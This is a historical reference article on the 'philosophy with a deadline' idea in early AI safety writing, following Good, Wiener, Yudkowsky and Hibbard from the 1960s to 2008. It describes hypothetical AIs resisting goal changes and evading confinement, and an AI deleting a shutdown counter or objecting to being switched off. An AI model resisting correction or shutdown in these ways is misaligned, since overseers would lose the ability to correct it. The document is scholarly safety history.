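# Origins of the "philosophy with a deadline" framing in early AI safety writing

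## What the phrase means and the ideas it rests on

"Philosophy with a deadline" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for theoretical questions that people will need to answer before machines surpass human intelligence. Examples include what such a machine should value, how it should weigh evidence, and how it should decide whether a change to its own program is an improvement. Philosophers have mostly been free to leave such questions open, because little depended on settling them by any particular year. Bostrom argued that some of them may now have a deadline, even if nobody knows when it is.

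The phrase had been published by 4 November 2013, when *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a MIRI blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, credited it to Bostrom. It is also a section title in the last chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The phrase rests on a slightly different idea that is about a decade older. In the 2000s, writers at the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, argued that a theory of safe AI had to be complete before anyone built general AI. Bostrom's phrase came with advice about which questions able people should work on first, and one can take that advice without believing that the theory must be complete before general AI is built.

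Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and wrote much of its early work. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) gives its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. Bostrom was the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes his *Superintelligence* as analytic rigour applied to "a messy corpus of ideas that emerged at the margins of academic thought", which included the Singularity Institute.

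### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can, unlike a program that only plays chess. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field, which is close to the working definition Fitch put to Bostrom in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*. Neither definition requires consciousness. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) set that question aside in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, arguing that a machine without experiences could still outdo people at steering the future toward its goals.

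A seed AI starts out less capable than people, but its makers build it to improve its own design. If each improvement makes it better at finding the next, the result may be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence caused by AI improving AI. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion too fast for people to correct mistakes while it happens. An intelligence explosion that took twenty years would be slow enough for people to watch it and step in.

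Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for AI whose goals benefit people and stay that way as it improves itself. It does not mean a hostile machine under restraint. The Singularity Institute's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) rejects piling up safeguards against an AI's wishes, because if the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, its makers have already lost. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) also rules out any solution that depends on the AI staying dim or believing falsehoods. The problem of making an AI's goals and conduct what people intend is now usually called alignment.

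### Three claims that are easy to run together

The history is easier to follow with three claims kept apart. The labels are this reference's own.

The ordering claim is that people must solve the safety problem before anyone builds AGI or superintelligence. *So You Want to Save the World*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says that for the arrival of machine superintelligence to go well, people need to solve a set of problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy "before the Singularity happens".

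The content claim is that the work that must come first is largely philosophy, such as working out what to value and how to reason. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* warns that philosophical mistakes "could be fatal" when humanity builds the first self-improving AGI. Muehlhauser had fairly technical mistakes in mind. Solomonoff induction, for instance, is a mathematical method of learning from evidence that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. Some sophisticated thinkers had declared that it solved the problem of how to infer the unobserved from the observed. Muehlhauser replied that, for subtle reasons, it does not quite solve the problem, and a machine that reasoned this way would presumably have the same flaw. His model of success was causation, which philosophers had argued about for centuries before Judea Pearl and others, in the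 1990s, turned part of it into mathematics that software can now run.

The priority claim is that thinkers should put questions with a deadline ahead of questions that can wait. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's last chapter, summarizes the advice as working on time-sensitive problems instead of timeless ones.

One can hold any of these claims without the others. An engineer who thinks safety depends mostly on testing and better training methods can accept the ordering claim but reject the content claim. Someone who expects humanity to manage with an unfinished theory rejects the ordering claim, but may still think a philosopher would do better to spend the next ten years on machine values than on free will. The priority claim follows from the other two only with the further assumption that extra effort now brings the answers sooner.

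A thought experiment that appeared in print before the phrase did combines all three ideas. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppable genie who will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles and then enforce them exactly and forever throughout the universe. If nobody has a complete set by then, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. Moral philosophy would then be more urgent than climate change. The thought experiment illustrates the worry well, but as an argument it assumes most of what critics dispute, because it stipulates that the genie takes its instructions literally and that nobody can revise them later.

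### Two warnings from the 1960s

The fear that machines will replace humanity is much older than computers. Muehlhauser's timeline of the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), begins with Samuel Butler in 1863. But two papers from the 1960s contain the main parts of the later argument.

One of these ideas comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the step past human level to be short, since if somebody could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, twice the money would probably buy an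 ultraintelligent one.

Good favored building the machine early rather than waiting. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In this account the machine comes first and helps people find the means to control it, which is nearly the reverse of the ordering claim. Good suggested that such a machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant.

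Good's other writings, which Muehlhauser quotes, differ on whether people should settle such questions before building the machine. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, a deadline of sorts. But in 1982 he observed that 2,500 years of work had left the problems of philosophy nowhere near solution, and that one option was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it. The Singularity Institute adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but not this option. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's 1965 paper and gives the Institute's aim as reducing the risk that such an explosion causes a catastrophe.

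The other paper is by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, based his case on machines that act faster than people can follow, without assuming superintelligence. Checkers programs of the day learned by adjusting the weight they gave to features of the game, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer could in principle work out what such a machine was doing, but that understanding might come long after the machine had finished. Wiener gives the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the spell to stop it. He also describes a bottle factory programmed for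 maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener concluded from this that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, and not just a showy imitation of it. This is the closest either paper comes to the ordering claim, but it is weaker because it applies only to machines that people cannot interrupt. For machines in general, Wiener asked that human understanding develop in step with their performance, not that it be complete beforehand.

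It is harder to show that Wiener influenced the Institute than that Good did. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong post, notes how strongly Wiener's article overlaps with the site's own discussions of AI risk. That reads more like noticing a parallel than acknowledging a source.

### The ordering claim, premise by premise

If Good's machine is also one that nobody can interrupt, Wiener's rule applies to it, and most of the ordering claim follows. Written out, the argument runs:

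1. AI may pass human level quickly.
2. Its goals will not be good by default.
3. People cannot repair those goals afterwards.
4. The solution takes a long time to find.

Therefore people must finish the work before they build such an AI.

The "may" in the opening line makes this a precautionary argument. It requires a serious chance of a fast rise and stakes high enough for that chance to matter. It also goes further than the best-known argument in Bostrom's book. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reconstructs Bostrom's argument as concluding that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. A person could accept that whole argument and still expect the solution to be quick and easy.

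Muehlhauser and Bostrom give two grounds for the premise about speed. The first is self-improvement, much as in Good. The second is what they call computing overhang. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence stays out of reach, then when somebody finally writes the software, there will already be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the premise at length with Yudkowsky, in exchanges that MIRI collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If the rise is slow, people can learn from early failures, as they do with other technologies. That would considerably weaken the ordering claim but not refute it, since Wiener's machines were dangerous without being cleverer than their owners.

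One objection to the premise about goals is that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. This shows that bad goals are possible, but the premise requires them to be likely. Two further arguments support that. The first is that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources, so even a machine built to prove a theorem would want the resources people live on. The second is that attempts to write down good goals tend to misfire. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of a machine told to minimise human suffering, which could do so by painlessly killing everyone. Later disputes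 about whether modern training methods give AI systems decent goals by default are about this premise.

*What is Friendly AI?* explains why people could not repair an AI's goals later, using the example of a factory AI whose absolute goal is to paint cars green. When people at the factory decide they want red cars, the AI predicts that a new goal would lead it to paint fewer cars green. That is a loss by its present goal, so it resists the change. The article proposes an AI that treats its goals as uncertain and as having come from people who may have made mistakes. This makes repair possible, but only if the designers build it in from the start, so the work of making an AI correctable also falls before the deadline.

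Proposals to switch off or confine a dangerous AI are objections to the same premise. Good had already responded to the first proposal in 1970, arguing that the machine could recommend its own operators, choose ones with no reason to worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Muehlhauser and Bostrom respond to the second by saying that humans would have to outwit a superhuman intelligence, and that other, less careful teams would soon build unconfined machines anyway. Their second point is about competition between developers, and it would hold even if confinement worked perfectly. Plans to release AI systems gradually and correct each one as problems appear also depend on repair being possible.

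The remaining premise, about time, is supported by the record of moral philosophy, which has not produced an agreed theory in over two thousand years. The Singularity Institute's own early view counts against it. In 2001, *What is Friendly AI?* estimated that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with creating AI at all, though it still called for the work to be done at once. Good's 1982 suggestion challenges the premise differently, by having the machine do the slow part. Later proposals to hand much of safety research to AI systems take the same approach. But people would have to trust the machine's answers before they knew how to build a trustworthy machine, which is a reason to start with weaker machines.

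A reader could also accept every premise and still doubt that anyone could meet the demand. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, a 2013 post, asked how a team could be justified in believing that it had complete and fully correct solutions to such a diverse range of philosophical problems. If no team could be justified in believing this, the ordering claim becomes an argument against building the machine at all rather than a research plan.

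Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars: the problem might be hundreds of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. His well-known objection is to the priority claim, that people should be working on the problem now. It does not bear on the ordering claim, which includes no date and could be true of a machine that arrives in 2400. A commenter on *Superintelligence 29*, who thought Ng's position somewhat reasonable, noted a weakness in the comparison. Overcrowding on Mars would be obvious when it came, but the moment when safety work becomes tractable may not be, and it may come only after it is too late to do anything.

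## 2000 to 2003: from a deadline for building AI to a deadline for making it friendly

The Singularity Institute grew out of a plan to build AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky announced the plan to a mailing list on 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), and gave 2010 as the target date. The plan itself, a long web document called *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), proposed building a seed AI to reach the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than human. In it he said he thought 2005 would be a better date than 2010.

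### Outracing nanotechnology

The dates came from nanotechnology rather than AI. Nanotechnology here means machines of molecular size that could build almost anything, including weapons and copies of themselves. Yudkowsky expected its arrival to bring on nuclear war, war with nanotechnological weapons, or possibly worse, and saw a significant chance that humanity would not survive. He argued that the Cold War never turned nuclear because nuclear weapons have built-in limitations, which the new weapons would lack. He thought the world needed a smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe before those weapons existed, and that AI was the quickest way to get one. He summarized the argument as "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

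To find the date, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. His estimates were 2020 for AI, 2010 or earlier for nanotechnology, and 2040 for uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. At those rates, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology. He thought effort and money could close that gap, because AI is comparatively easy to speed up, but that nobody could bring uploading forward by thirty years. He called most of these figures best guesses. For nanotechnology, he had interpolated between experts' guesses and adjusted for recent news. An earlier version of his estimate gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, which is a wide range from which to derive a deadline of 2010, let alone 2005.

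The plan was to create an industry. Volunteers would develop a new programming language and an open-source AI architecture, companies would adopt them because they made software cheaper to write, and the industry would then attract the money and talent needed to build a seed AI. A nonprofit, the future Singularity Institute, would coordinate the effort. In *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) had already imagined this institute testing an AI in July 2007.

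In the plan, safety was a feature of particular software releases. The second major version of the AI architecture was to have an interim goal system, because self-improving programs would by then be interacting worldwide and might conceivably take off. The third was to have a "safe" and fairly complete goal system, with almost all the precautions a real AI would need. But Yudkowsky's schedule did not include a theory of safe goals, and the programmers did not have to complete one before going on.

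This followed from how he compared the risks. If the likely alternative was extinction around 2010, an AI delayed for the sake of better goals might arrive too late to help anyone. He did not think people could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get." He reasoned the same way about uploading. He doubted that minds which began as humans were likely to be nicer than minds which began as AIs. Even if they were, he thought, sabotaging AI projects would lower the chance of any Singularity and make a nanotechnological war more likely.

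Yudkowsky also saw the goal system as a fairly small matter. He expected the seed AI to improve itself until it could decide what to do next, so its makers did not have to settle much in advance. He considered the rest an engineering question for whoever knew the AI best, who was unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal, "and that's enough for me." His nightmare was that the institute's board would lose its nerve once the AI was ready to run and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", named after the rules that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. So in 2000 he saw last-minute worry about the AI's goals mainly as a threat to the project. His reasoning did not yet include the premise that an AI's goals will be bad by default, on which the later argument depends.

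Even if AI lost the race to nanotechnology, there would have been reason to hurry. Yudkowsky suggested survival stations in space, but he thought the most effective preparation was to design a cruder seed AI in advance, to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. *Major Technologies*, a mailing-list post from January 1999, likewise says that once nanotechnology can supply the hardware for a seed AI, a Singularity "must be attempted immediately".

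### What Friendliness was to be

The institute was founded in July 2000 and soon dropped much of the plan. Yudkowsky later added a note to the document explaining that a better understanding of seed AI might let a private team do the job with fewer resources, without an open-source project or a new industry.

That September he interrupted his work on the AI's design to write what he called a small subpaper about Friendly AI. Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that by April the subpaper was more than twice as long as the rest of the design document. Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June 2001. It provided the background for the institute's Guidelines on Friendly AI, a set of design features that developers should build in early to avoid rebuilding their systems later.

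Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to hold in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, and in anything it might later become. That ruled out restraints that depend on an AI's limitations, because they fail once the AI gets smarter.

Yudkowsky also wanted designers to assume the worst about how much smarter AI would become, and how soon. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Engineers of Friendly AI should likewise assume that the AI would reach superintelligence in weeks or hours without human help, could hide unfriendly thoughts, and would have its own powerful nanotechnology. Under these assumptions, the programmers could not count on being able to shut it down, and would have to get the first version to transhumanity, meaning intelligence beyond the human level,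 without making an unrecoverable error. Designers could adopt these assumptions as a safety margin without believing them, but Yudkowsky thought an extremely fast takeoff, the central assumption, was the most likely outcome as well as the one with the highest stakes.

Yudkowsky told designers to assume that the programmers would make "fundamental philosophical errors", and much of the document is about an AI that would help to find and fix them. Such an AI treats what programmers type as evidence about the right goals. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it, the AI can learn that what a programmer types may differ from what the programmer means. Later it learns from cases where the programmer had a fact wrong, and later still from cases where the programmer's moral reasoning was wrong. Eventually it should be able to examine the causes that produced its own goals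 and treat a flaw in them, or in the design of its whole goal system, as a mistake to correct. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI built like this could handle any moral problem that a human could. He called the conclusion "very tentative", since it was still new in April 2001.

He also described what such an AI should converge on. He divided a human mind into the machinery that nearly everyone shares, the abilities that vary along a bell curve, and the personal layer of beliefs and memories. He thought the AI should ground its morality in the first two, taken across all of humanity, and use nothing from its programmers' personalities. Selfish preferences would mostly cancel out because each favors a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other. If 95% of people think an even split is fair, the other 5%, who each want the entire solar system, do not change the result. It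 is less clear what would happen to group loyalty, which is also very widespread, because members of large groups would outnumber members of small ones instead of canceling them out.

On this view, the work that had to come first was partly philosophy, consistent with the content claim. The philosophy people needed was a theory of how moral reasoning corrects itself, and the AI could answer many moral questions afterwards.

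The theory also did not have to be perfect. Yudkowsky asked that a Friendly AI be at least as trustworthy as an uploaded human who had self-improved to superintelligence. If it was not obviously that good, he asked that the safety gained by waiting another day be small compared with the risk of "planetary Armageddon" from military nanotechnology, biological warfare or an unfriendly AI. The new theory thus kept the old race with nanotechnology as a limit on how long programmers could go on improving it.

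### Controlled ascent

The 2000 plan set a date as its deadline, but *Creating Friendly AI* ties the deadline to what the AI can do. Under its guidelines, a commercial project with a serious chance of reaching transhumanity should add each structural feature one step before the AI needs it. For example, by the time an AI can resist changes to its goals, it should already treat those goals as possibly wrong. The institute aimed to stay two or more steps ahead because it was deliberately trying to build an AI that would pass human level.

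A schedule like this breaks down if the AI skips steps. Yudkowsky gave the example of Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules of thumb. When Lenat switched it on, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had regarded it as a risk. The builders of the first atomic bomb, by contrast, took seriously a chance of perhaps three in a million that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and three physicists wrote a paper to rule it out.

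An AI can skip steps because the possibility of a hard takeoff depends on how much computing power the AI has and how well it rewrites its own code, not on how much Friendliness the programmers have put in. The longer AI takes to invent, the more computing power will be available, so a takeoff could begin at a lower level of intelligence and go faster. Yudkowsky thought an unfriendly transhuman AI would probably mean a total loss for humanity, even if its makers had locked it in a basement with only a text terminal. Any work on Friendliness therefore "has to be done before the point where transhumanity is reached."

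This is the ordering claim, stated outright less than eighteen months after the plan to build AI before nanotechnology arrived. It is a mild version, because programmers could write the AI and the theory at the same time, as long as the theory stayed ahead.

If the AI reached the brink of a takeoff first, it should wait for the programmers to catch up. Yudkowsky called this delay a controlled ascent and showed how to build one into a primitive self-improving program. On a normal day the program makes about 1,000 improvements, such as finding a new rule of thumb or tuning a setting, and a counter records each one. In the simplest version, if the program makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours, the computer pages the programmers, saves the program and shuts it down. The computer checks the total after every improvement because a program on a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

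A more flexible version counts only the improvements that no programmer has approved. A team that approves the day's improvements every evening will never set it off. If the whole team goes on holiday for two weeks and the program keeps to its normal pace, about 14,000 unapproved improvements accumulate, well short of the limit. If the program speeds up to 10,000 an hour, programmers who are watching can keep approving them and let it run, but if nobody is there, it reaches the limit in five hours.

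Yudkowsky also thought an immediate shutdown was too extreme. In his refined version, the program might send a warning at 10,000 unreviewed improvements. At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself but keeps running. Some learning may continue automatically, so the computer waits until 51,000 to save the program and shut it down. The programmers can then work on Friendliness until it catches up with the AI's abilities.

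In this example, the deadline becomes something programmers can measure. It arrives when the AI has changed too much since people last checked it, and the programmers can postpone it by making the AI wait. Yudkowsky thought a permanent delay was probably impossible to justify in any reasonable goal system, Friendly or not. A long pause would also let a less careful project take the lead, so he wanted the pause to be short compared with the differences in speed between projects. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" for as long as the pause lasted.

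Yudkowsky called the counter "only a makeshift safeguard". It measures the number of improvements the program makes, not their quality, so it would miss a takeoff that came from a few excellent ones. It would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. An AI tidying its own code might delete the counter, mistaking it for a bug. A more intelligent AI would notice that it had been switched off for eight hours and might conclude that this was bad. Beyond that level, Yudkowsky argued, a safeguard works only if the AI's own goals support it, so the AI must have reason to believe that too much unsupervised improvement could make it unfriendly. For moderately intelligent AIs, he proposed combining goals with an automatic shutdown. The AI would have a goal of not improving further at 50,000 improvements and a goal of shutting down at 51,000, with an automatic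 shutdown at 51,050 in case it had done neither.

Yudkowsky noticed the awkward consequence that an AI that really understood why it should wait would probably already be Friendly enough to go ahead safely. He answered that accepting a request to slow down requires less of an AI than working out the reasons for itself. That seems right, but it leaves the counter most dependable in primitive programs, which are also the least likely to take off. In more capable programs, it works only as well as the theory of Friendliness does, so it can give researchers time to finish the theory but cannot replace it. Yudkowsky still recommended the counter for every self-improving system because it took little effort to add and required no new research.

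### Why not slow everyone down?

Yudkowsky thought programmers should sometimes make an AI wait, but he argued against society making AI research wait, mainly because of computing power. More computing power makes AI easier to build, since brute force can replace understanding, but it does not obviously make Friendliness easier, because that takes insight and good design. Yudkowsky thought that in 2001 building an AI took more genius than making one Friendly, so anyone who managed the first could hopefully manage the second. Faster computers would eventually reverse this. Any good hacker might then be able to build an AI, and with enough computing power somebody might create one by accident. He concluded that the best time to create Friendly AI was shortly after AI first became feasible.

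The argument shows that delay has a downside, but delay might also help, because people could spend the extra years on the theory. Whether the downside outweighs the benefit depends on how quickly the theory advances compared with the hardware, which he did not estimate.

Yudkowsky was fairly optimistic about rival projects. He expected Friendliness to take no more than a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careless team would save little time by leaving it out. This would change if computing power became so plentiful that teams could evolve AIs instead of designing them. Friendliness would then take most of the programmers' effort, and a team that skipped it would win. He wrote that humanity might then survive with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

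Yudkowsky marked each policy he considered with a plus or a minus, and he gave regulation a minus. He thought lawmakers would choose rules that sounded reassuring, such as laws of conduct that the AI could never override, and would treat the features that let an AI correct its goals as loopholes. Inspectors could verify that a system had particular features, but not that the programmers had understood the ideas behind them, just as a law requiring modular code would produce code that merely looked modular. A review board would do some good only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it might cause chaos in all the others. He preferred informal pressure, and trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers.

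That trust fits badly with what he said about computing power. If better hardware keeps lowering the skill needed to build an AI, the leading project may be the one with the most hardware. He partly conceded this when he wrote that if funding mattered more than intelligence, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness.

Relinquishment, which means giving up a technology altogether, also got a minus. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that "we" must give up AI and other dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that there was no such "we", and that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. He argued that if most countries banned AI, computing power would keep growing, putting AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker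 in a basement. The ban would also drive research out of sight and stop ideas about Friendliness from spreading. As a test case, he suggested that anyone who believed they could halt progress in computing worldwide should first get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

He thought people found relinquishment attractive because they treat all risks to humanity's survival as equally unacceptable. They may then prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, with a supposed 5% chance of facing none, to facing a 20% risk for certain. The first option has about an 86% chance of disaster. But the numbers are only an illustration, and they support building AI only if the risk with Friendly AI really is the 20% one, which is the point in dispute.

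Selective support, which means choosing a preferred technology and speeding it up, got the plus. The institute was already doing this for Friendly AI. Yudkowsky argued that AI should come before nanotechnology because safe AI would do more to reduce the dangers of nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would to reduce those of AI. So the urgency of the 2000 plan remained, but it now applied to Friendly AI in particular.

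### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought all this left out politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation), Hibbard (2003) called the omission a fundamental error. He argued that the dangerous AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than researchers' desktop machines, and that whoever owned those computers would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, backed by an agency with power to monitor AI development and enforce rules, could make them protect everyone's interests. Hibbard has turned out to be right about who would own the most powerful systems.

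Hibbard found the Guidelines too vague to restrain such owners. Words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" had no rigorous definitions, so an owner could interpret them to suit itself. The full definition of Friendliness did not help, because only a superintelligence could know people well enough to separate the shared layers of their minds. Until it became superintelligent, the AI would learn from whatever values its programmers gave it. Hibbard also thought that Yudkowsky's model of intelligence relied too much on Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities in light of evidence) and too little on learning from experience and reward.

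Yudkowsky, who had changed his mind about his own approach in late 2002, replied within a day. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the "problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that nobody yet knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values, so people fighting over which values to give it were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did learn how could just as easily give it values that represented all of humanity, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would settle for something as small as profit. His claim that nobody knew how is a serious answer to Hibbard, but his claim about what a capable person would choose is a guess about character and does not address Hibbard's point that the choice would belong to the owner.

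Yudkowsky largely agreed about the undefined terms. *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete", and he was alarmed that he lacked the full specification. A working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, the information that reaches the AI, and computations the AI knows how to perform. It would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them from scratch. This means that the institute's own Guidelines could add little safety, and that the theory has to meet a higher standard before anyone can rely on it. He conceded nothing on Bayesian reasoning, and compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine.

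Yudkowsky thought he and Hibbard disagreed about regulation because they pictured AI differently, and he listed six assumptions behind Hibbard's proposals that he rejected. He understood Hibbard to be imagining AIs as powerful tools that amplify their users' goals and improve gradually, at about the same rate for everyone, with no first AI that leaves the rest behind. Their makers could set their values as they liked, and a government employee could inspect those values. Yudkowsky wrote that if such systems raised disputes that voters could understand, he might dismiss the matter as "ordinary politics", but he was concerned with AIs capable of a hard takeoff.

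Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it was published, made much the same diagnosis in a message on 23 May, which Hibbard (2003) quoted three days later in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Goertzel thought that much of what the institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff than to a gradual one, which would allow many chances to make AI safe, including regulation and careful peer review. He forecast a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

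Hibbard accepted that timing mattered, but his deadline was for governments. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, because no current research was making real progress on connecting words to sensory experience. He then expected years or decades more before intelligence rose very quickly, since even a very intelligent machine would need long experience to learn good judgment. He thought people would see the machines coming, many would be frightened, and politicians would act. Until then, he thought regulation would do more harm than good. Governments had to act between the first intelligent machines and the rapid rise, and if they did not, he put the probability of unsafe AI close to 1.

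He agreed with Yudkowsky that a ban was impossible, but disagreed that rules would put the people who broke them ahead. He thought outlaw projects would be held back by having to hide their computers and staff, while a frightened public might pay for a safe AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also proposed rewarding the AI for human happiness, as shown by people's faces, voices and body language. This is much easier to specify than Yudkowsky's layers of values, but a powerful machine might find ways to produce happy faces that have little to do with happiness.

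Goertzel's distinction explains why the two disagreed about regulation, but it does not show who was right. Even a fast takeoff would start from an AI that somebody owned, with whatever goals the owner had wanted. A slow takeoff would give regulators time, but they would still need a standard to enforce, and according to Yudkowsky nobody yet knew how to write one. The institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he posted a draft.

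## 2002 to 2008: Yudkowsky's case for finishing the theory before writing the code

In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that nobody, including himself, yet knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values. In 2001 he had thought Friendliness was a small part of the work that programmers could do alongside the rest. By 2003 he had given up his plan to start coding and wanted the theory finished first.

### The change of mind

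Yudkowsky dates the change to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realizing that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, so far as they amounted to anything, would have destroyed the world. He had no code ready to run but did not accept that as an excuse, because he had "proposed and intended to build the gun" and to fire it. He decided to stop and admit that he did not know how to do this yet.

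Yudkowsky lost standing by admitting that he was not ready. In his experience, AGI researchers respected people with working code, gave some credit to people who needed only money to begin, and gave none to people who said they were not ready. He thought this was partly why he had avoided saying it. He had also never quite believed that he could fail. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he assumed that any Singularity people lived to see would be too intelligent to go wrong.

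Yudkowsky's earlier arguments implied that a project should go ahead if it was better than the alternatives. In 2000 he weighed a hurried AI against a nanotechnological war, and in 2001 he allowed programmers to launch an imperfect Friendly AI if waiting another day was riskier. He now saw that he "was not being graded on a curve." The most careful AI project in the world could still kill everyone, just as the best of ten bridge designs could still collapse. He also thought ignorance had made the risk look tolerable, since people who do not know how a thing fails cannot work out how much harm their ignorance could do. His new rule was to go ahead only once he knew the project was safe.

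This rule is too strict to apply in every situation. If a rival is about to launch an AI with a 99% chance of killing everyone, first launching one with a 90% chance would be less bad. Carl Shulman, commenting under the post, accepted that it can make sense to cut precautions to beat a more reckless project, but warned that people apply the argument in a biased way. Yudkowsky's own history supports the warning. He had claimed to be accounting for the risk of a fundamental mistake, but later decided that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed him.

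He wrote this account six years afterwards, in a series of posts about how he learned to think clearly, and he tells it as a conversion story. His writing from nearer the time is less dramatic. In a message dated 9 December 2002, which a commenter quotes under the post, he offered his ideas for enhancing human intelligence to anyone who could spend at least $100 million a year on the work. Nobody was paying that kind of attention, he wrote, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting more powerful. So he still saw AI as the practical route and still felt hurried. The commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after changing his mind, but he had clearly changed it by his exchange with Hibbard the following May.

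A year later, Yudkowsky (2004) gave another account of his mistake in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He wrote that at sixteen he had badly misunderstood how morality works, and so thought that any sufficiently powerful self-improving AI would turn out Friendly. He did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty, around 2000. This account has no crisis in 2002. He conceded that his first theory was nowhere near right, but he could see the foundations of his new one in it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that he was trying to build a superintelligence in 2000, realized in 2001 that it would not necessarily be friendly, and realized in 2003 that this problem would be hard.

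Accounts differ slightly on the dates, but in those that separate the two steps, Yudkowsky saw that there was a problem well before he saw how hard it was. He already had a deadline in 2001, when he wrote that work on Friendliness had to come before transhumanity. After that, he raised his estimate of how much work had to be finished by the deadline.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

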